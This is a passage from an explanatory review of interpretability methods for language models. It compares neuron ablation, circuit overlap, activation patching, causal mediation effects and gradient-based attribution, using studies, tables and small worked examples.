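The low-activity result is less surprising if "lowest" means most negative. Block outputs can be positive or negative, so the lowest-ranked units may have outputs far from zero, and setting them to zero would then be a large change. In that case, the low-activity set would be a poor example of units that play no part in the task. This would not explain why zeroing the top-ranked units also had no more effect than zeroing random ones.

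Jamaa and colleagues then tested whether the two localizers identify units with different functions. Ablating the arithmetic units lowered performance on all three theory-of-mind benchmarks more than ablating the theory-of-mind units did, which rules out a crossed double dissociation between these sets. This may not surprise neuroscientists much, because the multiple demand network is thought to help with difficult tasks of all kinds, and keeping track of who knows what in a long story is difficult.

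The small number of stories may be part of the problem. A localizer that always takes the top 1% of units returns a full set even if no unit in the model distinguishes false beliefs from outdated photographs. In that case, with ten stories of each kind, about one unit in a hundred would still have a $t$ above 2.55 by chance. Ten stories of each kind are enough to find the theory-of-mind regions in people, but neuroscientists know roughly where in the brain to look.

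### Forty-six tasks in four domains

The best evidence for a double dissociation in language models comes from Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*. They chose 46 tasks from four domains that depend on different networks in the human brain: eight on language, 20 on formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and computer code), nine on physical reasoning and nine on social reasoning. They tested six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters.

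Every task consists of pairs of problems that differ slightly but have different answers. In one task, for example, "The actresses" is followed by "stand" and "The actress" by "stands", while in another, a hollow rubber duck floats and an iron chain sinks. For each task, Han and colleagues scored every feed-forward neuron with attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate how much the answer would change if the neuron took its value from the other problem in the pair. They kept the top 0.1%, which was between 1,311 and 2,523 neurons depending on the model.

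They then ablated the neurons selected for one task while the model worked on a different task, for all 2,070 ordered pairs of tasks. They replaced each neuron's activation with its activation on the other version of the problem the model was working on. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks came from the same domain and 2.5 points when they came from different domains.

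| Domain | Own neurons, own tasks | Own neurons, other domains' tasks | Other domains' neurons, own tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| Language | 20.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 | 3.7 |

The results show a clear crossed pattern for language. Language neurons matter much more than other neurons on language tasks, but much less than the other domains' own neurons on those domains' tasks. For social reasoning, the differences go in the same direction but are not statistically significant ($p$ = 0.074 and 0.146).

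The overall figure of 25.9 makes the effect look more uniform than it is. Formal reasoning has 20 tasks, so it supplies 380 of the 580 within-domain pairs. Giving each domain equal weight would reduce the average to about 19. The columns for other domains average over three domains, so they could hide a larger effect between two of them, such as physical and social reasoning.

Han and colleagues never tested a set of neurons on the task used to select it, which avoids the most obvious circularity. However, some of the tasks are very similar. Three of the eight language tasks test whether a noun agrees with a word like "this" or "these", and the arithmetic tasks include the same kinds of sum in digits and in words. Seven of the nine physical tasks share one prompt format, with two solved examples before the question. Some of the within-domain damage may therefore come from testing neurons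 on a slightly altered version of the task used to select them. But the grouping also extends to less similar tasks, since arithmetic and code shared many more neurons than arithmetic and physical reasoning did.

The low figures across domains may also understate how much the tasks share, because the method cannot detect shared neurons that don't respond to the difference between the paired problems. For example, suppose every task needs a neuron whose activation is 5 whenever the prompt asks a question. Its activation is the same in both versions of each problem, so it gets a score of zero, and replacing one value with the other changes nothing. The results therefore show that the neurons models use to distinguish singular from plural are largely different from those they use to distinguish 86 + 15 from 86 + 16, but not that language and arithmetic have little in common inside the model.

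The separation is strongest among the highest-scoring neurons. In Qwen2.5-32B, ablating the top 0.05% of neurons lowered accuracy by 15.0 points within domains and 1.2 points across domains. Ablating the top 5% lowered it by 43.0 and 16.6 points, respectively.

### Vocabulary and the GPT-2 baseline

Tasks in the same domain also tend to use the same words. Social tasks mention people and feelings, while physical ones mention objects and materials, so the neurons might simply follow the subject matter. Han and colleagues tested this in two ways, both of which concern the overlap between sets of neurons. They measured overlap with the Jaccard index,

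$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

which is the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in at least one. It averaged 12.9% within domains and 3.0% across them. For two sets of equal size, 12.9% means that they have about 23% of their neurons in common, so even two tasks in the same domain have mostly different top neurons.

Han and colleagues first ran the same analysis on GPT-2 small (124 million parameters). It got both problems in a pair right 77% of the time for language, but only 3% for formal reasoning, 5% for physical reasoning and 9% for social reasoning. Guessing would give 25%. The overlap within domains was still 2.67 times the overlap across them, but without the language tasks the ratio fell to 1.57 and was only borderline significant ($p$ = 0.05). They conclude that the division among the three reasoning domains depends on being able to do the tasks, because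 GPT-2 also represents the meanings of social and physical words.

This baseline is weaker than it seems because GPT-2 usually preferred the same answer to both problems in a pair, which is also why it scored below chance. If its output hardly differs between the problems, there is little for attribution patching to measure, and the highest-ranked neurons may be mostly noise. A capable model could still group tasks by subject matter. The baseline also measures only overlap and includes no ablations.

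The second check directly compared how well neuron overlap and prompt similarity recover the four domains. Han and colleagues grouped the 46 tasks into four clusters by neuron overlap and scored how well the clusters matched the domains, where 1 is a perfect match and chance averages 0. The score was 0.78. They then clustered the tasks by prompt similarity instead, using four measures. The best, which uses a model trained to judge whether sentences have similar meanings, scored 0.39. Simple word counts scored 0.12.

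They also ran a regression to test whether sharing a domain predicts neuron overlap after controlling for prompt similarity. It did with all four similarity measures, but the coefficient was 0.14 with the sentence-similarity measure and 0.38 to 0.47 with the others. Similar meanings therefore seem to explain much, but not all, of the overlap. The measures used only the prompts, so they don't account for similar answers. Many of the formal tasks have numbers as answers, and a neuron that promotes numbers could matter to all of them without doing any arithmetic.

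### Why the studies disagree

Jamaa and colleagues found no separation between arithmetic and theory of mind, while Han and colleagues found domains that were mostly well separated. Model size can't be the main reason for the difference, because four of the six models in the later study, including Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, also appear in the earlier one. The methods differ in at least five ways.

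| | Jamaa and colleagues | Han and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| How they selected units | Activity in two kinds of text | Estimated effect on the answer |
| Kind of unit | Entry of a block's output | Feed-forward neuron |
| Share ablated | 1% | 0.1% |
| Replacement value | Zero | Value from the paired problem |
| Test | Existing benchmarks | Other tasks made of paired problems |

The selection method is the most likely cause. A localizer measures only selectivity, so it can pick units that the model doesn't use. Attribution patching also uses the gradient, which is near zero for such units. It therefore selects units by roughly the effect that the ablation then measures, so we should expect larger effects on related tasks.

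The kind of unit probably also affects how specific the damage is. A feed-forward neuron adds one contribution, $h_i v_i$, to a running total that passes from block to block. An entry of a block's output is part of that total and contains everything that earlier components have added to that entry. Setting that entry to zero removes many unrelated contributions, which makes specific damage harder to obtain.

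Han and colleagues checked the replacement value in Qwen2.5-32B. The table gives the drop in accuracy on other tasks in the same domain, then on tasks in other domains.

| Domain of the ablated neurons | Value from the paired problem | Average | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 19.6 / 0.4 | 6.2 / 0.6 | 8.5 / 0.7 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.9 / 2.7 | 8.0 / 0.6 | 6.2 / 0.7 |
| Physical reasoning | 14.9 / 3.6 | 1.8 / 0.6 | 3.7 / 0.6 |
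| Social reasoning | 5.6 / 1.5 | 1.9 / 0.6 | 1.5 / 0.6 |

The pattern holds for every value, so zero ablation alone doesn't explain the earlier failure. But the large drops appear only with a value that points to the wrong answer. When the neurons lose their information, the models can still do most of the tasks, perhaps because other neurons carry the same information.

The theory-of-mind tests also differed. Jamaa and colleagues used stories in which the model has to track what several characters know. Many of the social tasks in the later study, by Han and colleagues, are a single sentence long, such as asking how Ali feels after winning a competition. Han and colleagues also found their weakest effect in social reasoning, 1.5 points against 0.6 with zero ablation, so the two studies' results on it differ less than their conclusions suggest.

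Someone could settle much of this by selecting feed-forward neurons with both methods in the same model and running both groups of tests after ablating each set. If the localizer's neurons failed again, the selection method would explain the failure. If they worked, the kind of unit would be the better explanation.

### Circuits for grammar and arithmetic

Some researchers compare circuits instead of sets of neurons. A circuit is a small part of the model that can do a task almost as well as the whole. To check this, a researcher leaves the circuit alone and gives everything outside it the values from a counterfactual input. Hanna and colleagues measure the result as

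$$F = \frac{m_C - m_\emptyset}{m - m_\emptyset}$$

where $m$ is the intact model's score on the task, $m_C$ the score with only the circuit working normally, and $m_\emptyset$ the score when the whole model runs on the counterfactual input. $F$ is 1 if the circuit does as well as the whole model. This is a test of sufficiency, whereas ablating a set of neurons tests necessity.

Hanna and colleagues compared five "formal" tasks, which concern the form of language, such as subject-verb agreement, with five "functional" tasks, which use language for something else, such as recalling a capital city or comparing two years. In five models of 2 to 8 billion parameters, they took the smallest circuit that reached an $F$ of at least 0.85. If models had one network for grammar and vocabulary, as people seem to, circuits for the formal tasks should overlap a lot with each other and hardly at all with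 circuits for the functional tasks.

Hanna and colleagues found little overlap between the circuits for different tasks, even when both tasks were formal or both were functional. The median Jaccard index was 0.15 between two formal tasks, 0.11 between two functional ones and 0.11 between a formal and a functional one. But when they ran one task's circuit on another task, the formal circuits did better on other formal tasks than on functional ones. The two measures therefore support different conclusions about whether formal tasks share mechanisms that functional tasks don't use.

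One reason is that these circuits vary in size, which limits how much they can overlap. The circuit for subject-verb agreement contains 0.71% of the model's connections on average, and the one for naming the colour of an object contains 3.00%. Even if the first lay entirely inside the second, their Jaccard index would be only about 0.24.

The circuits are also coarser than sets of neurons because they consist of connections between attention heads and whole feed-forward layers. Two tasks can share a connection by using the same layer, even if they use entirely different neurons inside it. This could explain why Han and colleagues, who reused two of these formal tasks, found about ten times as much overlap among language tasks as between language and other domains.

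Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, dealt with vocabulary more directly. They used the same kind of circuit in five models of up to 8 billion parameters, and designed tasks that separate the words in a problem from the ability it requires:

| Task | Input | Answer | Calculation needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculate in digits | 2 * 1 + 3 | 5 | Yes |
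| Calculate in words | two times one plus three | five | Yes |
| Write out in words | 2 * 1 + 3 | two times one plus three | No |
| Write out in digits | two times one plus three | 2 * 1 + 3 | No |

Kisako and colleagues found that calculation used similar circuits in digits and in words, and that writing out the same expression used a different one. The first two tasks require the same calculation but share no input or output vocabulary. The first and third have the same input, and the first and fourth both have answers in digits. The first task's circuit nevertheless resembled the second's more than the third's or fourth's, which is the opposite of what would be expected if circuits followed vocabulary.

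This is much better evidence against the vocabulary explanation than the GPT-2 baseline, at least for arithmetic. It doesn't quite rule that explanation out, because both calculation prompts begin with "The answer to" and the other two do not.

Kisako and colleagues also looked for overlap where it seemed most likely, in the nested structure that sentences and arithmetic expressions share. They asked models which part of "6 + 2 * 5" to calculate first, and which word heads the innermost phrase in sentences such as "many students study". The arithmetic and linguistic circuits remained largely separate. All three circuit and neuron studies used gradient-based scores to choose components, so they could share any errors in those scores.

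### From a set of neurons to a single neuron

A researcher who reads that "language neurons" and "arithmetic neurons" are separate might expect each neuron in the first set to encode something linguistic and nothing else. The ablations don't show this, because a set can be specific even if none of its members is. Suppose two neurons add to the scores for two tasks as follows:

| | Task A | Task B |
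|---|---|---|
| Contribution of neuron 1 | +1 | +0.5 |
| Contribution of neuron 2 | +1 | −0.5 |
| Change when both are ablated | −2 | 0 |

Ablating a pair of neurons can impair task A and leave task B unchanged even when ablating either neuron alone changes both tasks, because the two neurons' effects on task B cancel. In a set of 1,311 or more neurons, effects could cancel in many ways. The damage may also come from only a few of the neurons, in which case most of the set doesn't contribute to the result.

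The other difficulty is that a domain is much broader than a concept. Han and colleagues' language tasks include subject-verb agreement, choosing between "herself" and "himself", and naming the category to which sapphires belong. A neuron that matters to all of these is a poor candidate for a "plural" neuron. If damaging the neurons important for one language task also impairs other language tasks, that is good evidence for a language domain, but it makes those neurons less likely to encode a narrow concept.

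The same tasks would still work well for testing a single neuron. Suppose the highest-scoring neuron for subject-verb agreement encodes a plural. Ablating it alone, or together with its likely backups, should reduce the model's preference for "stand" after "the actresses". It should probably also affect the choice between "boy" and "boys" after "those", but it should not affect the choice between "herself" and "himself". All of these comparisons are within the language domain, so averaging over the domain hides the differences that would identify the neuron's concept.

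## Causal mediation and activation patching

Han and colleagues ablated each neuron by replacing its activation with the one it has on a paired problem. This is a form of activation patching, in which a researcher copies an activation from a run on one input into a run on another. The theory behind it, causal mediation analysis, comes from statistics and medicine. For example, a drug may cause headaches that lead patients to take aspirin, and the aspirin may also affect the disease. Doctors want to know how much of the drug's effect comes through the aspirin. In a network, the change of input corresponds to the drug and the neuron to the aspirin.

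### Total, direct and indirect effects

Let $x$ be an input that contains the concept, $x'$ a counterfactual input without it, and $h_i(x)$ the activation of neuron $i$ on $x$. In this notation, the effects that the computer scientist Judea Pearl defined in 2001 are

$$\text{total} = f(x) - f(x')$$
$$\text{indirect} = f(x';\, h_i \leftarrow h_i(x)) - f(x')$$
$$\text{direct} = f(x;\, h_i \leftarrow h_i(x')) - f(x')$$

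The total effect is how much the output changes when the concept appears in the input. The indirect effect is how much the output changes when the input stays the same but the neuron is set to the activation it would have if the concept had appeared. The direct effect is how much the output changes when the concept appears but the neuron is held at the activation it would have without the concept.

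In a network with output $\min(1, h_1 + h_2)$, where both neurons are 1 when the concept is present and 0 when it is absent, the total effect is $1 - 0 = 1$. The indirect effect through $h_1$ is $\min(1, 1 + 0) - 0 = 1$, and the direct effect is $\min(1, 0 + 1) - 0 = 1$. The direct and indirect effects add up to 2, twice the total effect, because either neuron alone can raise the output from 0 to 1 and each calculation counts that same change in full.

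Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, write the missing part as an interaction:

$$\text{interaction} = f(x) - f(x;\, h_i \leftarrow h_i(x')) - f(x';\, h_i \leftarrow h_i(x)) + f(x')$$

The total effect always equals the sum of the direct effect, the indirect effect and the interaction. The three small networks from the section on redundancy have the same total effect but different interactions:

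| Output | Total | Indirect through $h_1$ | Direct | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\min(1, h_1 + h_2)$: either neuron is enough | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| $(h_1 + h_2)/2$: each neuron adds half | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| $\max(0, h_1 + h_2 - 1)$: both are needed | 1 | 0 | 0 | +1 |

The direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect only when the interaction is zero, as in the linear model without an interaction term. *Cumulative Natural Direct and Indirect Effects for Causal Mediation Analysis* (2026) describes this model as the most widely used specification in the field.

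*MediPFN* (2026), a statistics paper, defines the indirect effect differently, measuring it with the treatment present, which here means $f(x) - f(x;\, h_i \leftarrow h_i(x'))$. Adding the direct effect then gives the total effect in every network, because the middle terms cancel. But this definition assigns the whole interaction to the neuron, so $h_1$ has an indirect effect of 0 when either neuron is enough and 1 when both are needed. Papers call both versions the "natural indirect effect", so readers have to check which one a paper uses. Here "indirect effect" means Pearl's version.

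### Gender bias in GPT-2

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) applied Pearl's definitions to the GPT-2 language models in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*. They gave the models prompts such as "The nurse said that" and measured bias as the probability of the pronoun that goes against the stereotype divided by that of the pronoun that fits it. In their worked example, "he" had a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. When they changed "nurse" to "man", the ratio rose to 13.1. They defined every effect as a proportional change, so the total effect was $13.1/0.14 - 1$, or about 93.

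To measure a neuron's indirect effect, they kept "nurse" in the prompt but set the neuron to the activation it has at "man". They did this with 17 sentence templates and 169 professions. The neurons were entries of each layer's output vector at the profession word, and of the word embedding (the vector that represents the word before the first layer), not feed-forward neurons.

In GPT-2 small, patching 4% of the neurons had as large an effect as patching all of them. Vig and colleagues concluded that a small part of the network carries the bias. The architecture explains some of this result. Patching the whole embedding at the profession word is the same as replacing "nurse" with "man", so it must reproduce the total effect, yet the embedding contains only about 8% of the neurons. Of the 4% that Vig and colleagues selected, 57% came from the embedding and the first layer after it.

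They also compared patching neurons separately with patching them together:

| GPT-2 model | Sum of single-neuron effects | Effect of patching all neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Distilled | 6.8 | 130.9 |
| Small | 4.0 | 112.3 |
| Medium | 3.5 | 116.0 |
| Large | 2.1 | 96.9 |
| Extra large | 2.9 | 225.2 |

Vig and colleagues took this as evidence that neurons amplify each other's effects, but a ratio of probabilities can produce such a gap even when neurons don't interact. The logarithm of the ratio is the logit difference, so neurons that simply add to the logit difference multiply the ratio. If two neurons each add 1, either one alone multiplies the ratio by 2.72, an effect of 1.72, while both together multiply it by 7.39, an effect of 6.39. With many small contributions, single effects that sum to 4.0 could give a joint effect of up to $e^4 - 1$, or about 54, on one prompt. Repeating the comparison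 with logit differences would show how much amplification remains.

### Patching in both directions

To patch a neuron, a researcher runs the model on one of two inputs and stores the neuron's activation. She then runs the model on the other input, replaces the neuron's activation with the stored one, lets everything after it run as usual, and records the output. She can patch in either direction, using either input to supply the stored activation.

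Denoising copies the neuron's activation from the concept-present run into the concept-absent run. It measures Pearl's indirect effect and tests whether the neuron's activation is sufficient to produce the behaviour without the concept in the input. Noising copies the activation from the concept-absent run into the concept-present run, and tests whether the neuron's response to the concept is necessary for the behaviour.

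| Output | Denoising $h_1$ | Noising $h_1$ | Conclusion about $h_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\min(1, h_1 + h_2)$ | 0 becomes 1 | 1 stays 1 | Sufficient, not necessary |
| $\max(0, h_1 + h_2 - 1)$ | 0 stays 0 | 1 becomes 0 | Necessary, not sufficient |

The same conclusions apply to $h_2$ by symmetry. A researcher who used only noising would miss both neurons in the network where either is enough, and one who used only denoising would miss both in the network where both are needed. A large effect in either direction is evidence that the network can use the neuron.

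Vaidyanathan and colleagues found both patterns among the attention heads of GPT-2 small on the task with Anna and Tom. One name mover, a head that promotes the right name, raised the logit difference by 2.575 under denoising but lowered it by only 0.294 under noising. Heads that detect the repeated name had almost no effect under denoising and a larger one under noising, presumably because their effect depends on the name movers also working.

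The sign of the interaction doesn't identify the other components involved. Four backup heads also had larger effects under denoising than under noising, as expected if they could stand in for the name movers. But for three of them, ablating the name movers changed the noising effect by at most 0.02, so something else must explain the difference.

How much the two directions disagree depends on the inputs. Vaidyanathan and colleagues proved that, for a smooth function, the interaction is no larger than

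$$\|\delta_M\| \times \|\delta_B\| \times \text{maximum curvature}$$

Here $\delta_M$ is how far changing the input moves the patched component's output, $\delta_B$ is how far it moves the signals that bypass the component, and the curvature describes how sharply the rest of the network's response bends between the two inputs. Inputs that barely differ can therefore produce little interaction. In GPT-2 small, when the inputs differed only in whether one word was singular or plural, the rankings of heads by denoising and noising had a correlation of 0.996. In a task about comparing years, where the inputs differed more, the correlation was 0.513. On that same task in GPT-2 XL, it was 0.10.

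Exact patching needs a separate run for every neuron and pair of inputs, so researchers studying large models often approximate it with gradients, as Han and colleagues did.

### Why patching and ablation can disagree

Disagreement can arise even when the neurons' contributions simply add. Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, proved this for an idealised network with three assumptions. Each component adds its own contribution to a running total. Deleting one contribution leaves all the others unchanged. The network's answer depends only on whether a linear score computed from the total is positive or negative. For neurons, the score is

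$$s(x) = c(x) + \sum_i \beta_i h_i(x)$$

where $c(x)$ comes from the rest of the network and $\beta_i$ is the change in score per unit of neuron $i$'s activation. Now take the concept-absent input $x'$ and either patch the neuron or delete its contribution:

$$\text{patching changes } s(x') \text{ by } \beta_i\,[h_i(x) - h_i(x')]$$
$$\text{ablation changes } s(x') \text{ by } -\beta_i\, h_i(x')$$

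The effect of patching a neuron depends on the difference between its activations on the two inputs, while the effect of ablating it depends on its activation on one of them. Khemais concluded that neither effect sets a limit on the other. A neuron can therefore be sufficient to change the answer under patching without being necessary under ablation.

His counterexample uses two neurons, with $c(x) = 0$ and $\beta_1 = \beta_2 = 1$. Each neuron's activation is 1 when the concept is present and −½ when it is absent (some activation functions allow negative values). The network outputs "yes" if the score is positive.

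| Run | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept present | 1 | 1 | 2 | Yes |
| Concept absent | −½ | −½ | −1 | No |
| Concept absent, $h_1$ patched | 1 | −½ | ½ | Yes |
| Concept absent, $h_1$ set to zero | 0 | −½ | −½ | No |

Patching either neuron changes the answer, but setting either to zero doesn't. The opposite happens if a neuron is equally active on both inputs, because patching it does nothing, while setting it to zero removes its entire contribution.

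The theorem concerns zero ablation, so it restates part of the problem of choosing a replacement value. If the researcher ablates with the counterfactual value instead, patching and ablation change the score by the same amount in opposite directions. The answers can then differ only because the two runs' scores start at different distances from zero. The theorem also assumes that other contributions stay unchanged, which excludes compensation. In a real transformer, later layers respond to both interventions, so the formulas are only approximate.

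Khemais illustrated the result with small transformers trained on an artificial lookup task. In one, patching the output of the first feed-forward layer changed the answer 85% of the time, yet ablation at the same layer left 57% of answers correct. This is weaker evidence than the theorem because the ablation removed only a few directions from the layer's output, while the patch replaced all of it, and 43% of answers were wrong after the ablation.

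### Choosing the counterfactual input

A patched neuron can respond to any difference between the two inputs, so the researcher has to make sure that the concept is the only relevant difference. Changing "nurse" to "man" changes the gender but also removes the occupation. Suppose a neuron is active for medical occupations and raises the probability of "she". Patching in its activation from "man" would switch it off and shift the prediction towards "he", so the neuron would look like a gender neuron.

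A second counterfactual can expose the mistake. "Woman" also lacks an occupation, so patching from "The woman said that" would switch the neuron off and again shift the prediction towards "he". A neuron that represented gender should not respond this way. The researcher could also use pairs such as "waiter" and "waitress", which differ in gender but not occupation. The medical neuron may still help the model arrive at "she", but it represents a kind of occupation.

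A counterfactual can also hide a component's role by changing too little. In the task with Anna and Tom, Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared two counterfactuals. One used three different names, so no name was repeated. Under noising with this counterfactual, all nine heads that help to detect the repetition ranked among the top 26 of 144, and one ranked second. The other counterfactual swapped the names, so the sentence still contained a repeated name. Four of the nine heads, including the one that had ranked second, then fell outside the top 26 because this counterfactual didn't test their role in detecting the repetition.

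### Predicting the output after each swap

Most patching experiments measure only how far the output moves. In a more demanding experiment, the researcher states in advance what the neuron represents and uses this hypothesis to predict the output after each patch. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) calls such a patch an interchange intervention. The hypothesis is a simple algorithm with named variables, and the researcher assigns each variable to a neuron or group of neurons. If swapping the values of neurons in the network always has the same effect as swapping the values of the matching variables in the algorithm, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. This means that the algorithm correctly describes, in less detail, how the network responds to these swaps.

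Their example is a task with four objects in two pairs. The right answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does, and "false" otherwise. A natural algorithm checks each pair separately and then compares the two results. Suppose the researcher thinks that one neuron records whether the first pair matches. She copies its activation from a run on A B B B, where the first pair doesn't match, into runs on other inputs:

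| Input | First pair matches | Second pair matches | Answer before the swap | Predicted answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A A B B | Yes | Yes | True | False |
| A A A B | Yes | No | False | True |

The same activation should change "true" to "false" in one case and "false" to "true" in the other. A neuron that only promoted the answer "false" would pass the first test and fail the second. Passing both is therefore good evidence for the claim about the neuron's content, provided that rival hypotheses predict different outputs.

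The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, the proportion of swaps after which the network gives the predicted answer. It needs a baseline because many swaps should leave the answer unchanged. If the two inputs agree on the variable half the time, a neuron with no influence will score 50% in a network that otherwise performs perfectly. Reporting the score separately for swaps that should change the answer avoids this problem.

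### Testing written explanations of neurons

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, used observation and intervention to check a large set of claims about single neurons. Earlier in 2023, Bills and colleagues had used GPT-4 to write short explanations, such as "days of the week", for about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL. They scored each explanation by asking GPT-4 to predict the neuron's activations from it and correlating the predictions with the real values. Explanations for about 1,700 neurons scored at least 0.8, and Huang and colleagues sampled 300 of these neurons.

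For the observational test, Huang and colleagues collected text that fitted each explanation and text that activated the neuron. On average, a neuron was active for 64% of the words and phrases that fitted its explanation, and 50% of the words and phrases that activated it fitted the explanation. The "days of the week" neuron responded to "Wednesday" but not to "Thursday", and it was active in a sentence about Philadelphia. They counted any activation above zero as a response, so some failures may have been faint responses to unrelated words.

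They suggest that such explanations could have scored so well because the original scores used ten excerpts per neuron, five that activated it most and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000" and its explanation is "the years 2000 and 2001". The ten excerpts will almost never include "2001", so the explanation can get a perfect score despite being half wrong.

The intervention test used tasks that depend on the concept and that the model performs perfectly. For a neuron explained as "years", one such task is to complete "The year after 2023 is". The researcher replaces the neuron's activation with its activation on another input, such as the same sentence with "college" in place of the year. If the neuron carries the information that the word is a year, the model should stop answering with the next year. Huang and colleagues found little or no sign that the neurons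 had the effects their explanations implied.

This result is good evidence against using the explanations to decide which neurons to edit, but weaker evidence that the neurons play no part in these tasks. Huang and colleagues note that each layer usually has several neurons with similar explanations, so patching one may leave the same information in the others. They also question whether single neurons are the right units to explain, since a model may store a concept as a pattern across many of them.

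### Neurons and directions

To test a pattern across many neurons, a researcher can patch along a direction in the layer's activation space. Let $h(x)$ be the vector of all the layer's activations on $x$ and $v$ a vector of length 1. The patched activations are

$$h(x') + \big[v \cdot h(x) - v \cdot h(x')\big]\,v$$

Patching along a direction $v$ copies the amount of $v$ in $h(x)$ and leaves everything at right angles to $v$ unchanged. Patching a single neuron is the case where $v$ points along that neuron's axis. Since there are infinitely many directions, researchers often use distributed alignment search, which trains $v$ until patching along it has the predicted effect on the output.

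Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that this search can find a direction that the network doesn't normally use. Suppose $h_1$ is 1 when the concept is present and 0 when it is absent, but its output weights are zero. Another neuron, $h_2$, is always 0, but the layer's contribution to the output equals $h_2$. The network must then get its information about the concept from elsewhere. Patching either neuron alone into the concept-absent run does nothing, and neither does patching both. But patching along the diagonal $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ gives

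$$(0, 0) + \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\,v = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}, \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

and the layer's contribution rises from 0 to ½. The change in $h_1$ has supplied the information, and the patch has used it to activate $h_2$, which the concept never activates by itself. Makelov and colleagues call $h_2$'s direction dormant and $h_1$'s disconnected.

Such a search can exploit many disconnected directions in feed-forward layers. In GPT-2 small, each feed-forward layer has 3,072 neurons but outputs only 768 numbers, so at least three quarters of the dimensions in its activation space have no effect on its output. In the task with Anna and Tom, Makelov and colleagues found a direction in a feed-forward layer that seemed to carry the positions of the names, although earlier work had found that the layer contributed very little. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) compares the 46.7% drop in the logit difference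 from patching along this direction with the 8% rise from patching the entire layer.

Checking for an unusually large patch will not reveal the problem. *Whose Effect Is It?* points out that the change along $v$ is never longer than the natural difference between the two activation vectors. In the example above, the natural difference has length 1 and the patch has length 0.71.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that the definition of an illusion also covers intuitive and desirable explanations. They attribute the illusions seen in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions.

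A small example supports the objection to the definition. Let $h_1$ and $h_2$ both be 1 when the concept is present and 0 when it is absent, and let the layer contribute $h_1 - h_2$ to the output. Patching both neurons leaves this contribution unchanged because their effects cancel, but patching $h_1$ alone raises it from 0 to 1. The axis of $h_1$ is an equal mixture of $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$, which tracks the concept but doesn't affect the output, and $(1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$, which affects the output but doesn't change with the concept. The axis therefore meets the definition of an illusory direction, even though $h_1$ is a selective neuron with a real effect that $h_2$ cancels.

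Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that an illusory direction can also be described as one of two directions that cancel each other. They consider it implausible that nearly every feed-forward layer between two communicating components would contain such a pair. This seems right for directions found by search, since the search will find a suitable mixture whether or not the network computes anything along it. It is less convincing for a neuron's own axis. The activation function acts on each neuron separately, so the network does compute $h_1$ as a distinct quantity, and a counterweight like those that Ahmad and colleagues found could cause the cancellation.

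Comparing the effect of patching a direction with that of patching the whole layer is therefore a useful check, but it can't settle whether the direction is genuine. Makelov and colleagues also found a direction for the positions of the names that they considered genuine, this time in the running total that passes between blocks. *Whose Effect Is It?* reports that patching along this direction also had a larger effect than patching the full vector. Makelov and colleagues accepted the direction because earlier work had already traced the circuit, which told them where to expect the information, and because they ran further experiments on how the model uses the direction.

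## Gradient-based attribution compared with intervention

GPT-2 small has 36,864 feed-forward neurons, so ablating or patching each one separately takes 36,864 forward passes (runs of the model from input to output) for every prompt. Gradients estimate the effects of these interventions with much less computation. The gradient $\partial f/\partial h_i$ is the rate at which the output $f$ changes when neuron $i$'s activation $h_i$ changes slightly and the later layers respond as usual. One backward pass, which works from the output back towards the input, gives this rate for every neuron.

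*Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) puts gradients and interventions in separate families of methods. The difference matters because a gradient is a slope at one point, while an ablation can move the activation far from that point.

### From slopes to scores

If the output changed in a straight line, multiplying the slope by the size of the change would give the exact effect of replacing a neuron's activation with a value $v$. In general, it gives an estimate:

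$$f(x) - f(x;\, h_i \leftarrow v) \;\approx\; \big(h_i(x) - v\big)\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial h_i}\Big|_{x}$$

With $v = 0$, the right-hand side is gradient times activation. With $v = h_i(x')$, the neuron's activation on the counterfactual input $x'$, it is attribution patching, which estimates the effect of noising. To estimate the effect of denoising, the researcher uses the same difference in activation but takes the gradient from the run on $x'$.

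Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in 2017, averages the gradient along a path. If $h$ is the vector of activations and $b$ is a baseline, such as all zeros, the score is

$$\text{IG}_i = (h_i - b_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial h_i}\big(b + \alpha(h - b)\big)\,d\alpha$$

In practice, researchers average the gradient at $m$ points between $b$ and $h$. The neurons' scores add up to $f(h) - f(b)$, a property called completeness.

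In the network with output $\min(1, h_1 + h_2)$, both neurons are 1 when the concept is present. The table gives each method's score for $h_1$ and its cost for a layer or model with $n$ neurons:

| Method | Score for $h_1$ | Cost per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0 | $n + 1$ forward passes |
| Gradient times activation | 0 | 1 forward, 1 backward |
| Integrated gradients from zero | 0.5 | About $m$ forward, $m$ backward |
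| Attribution patching, gradient from the concept-present run | 0 | 2 forward, 1 backward |
| Attribution patching, gradient from the concept-absent run | 1 | 2 forward, 1 backward |

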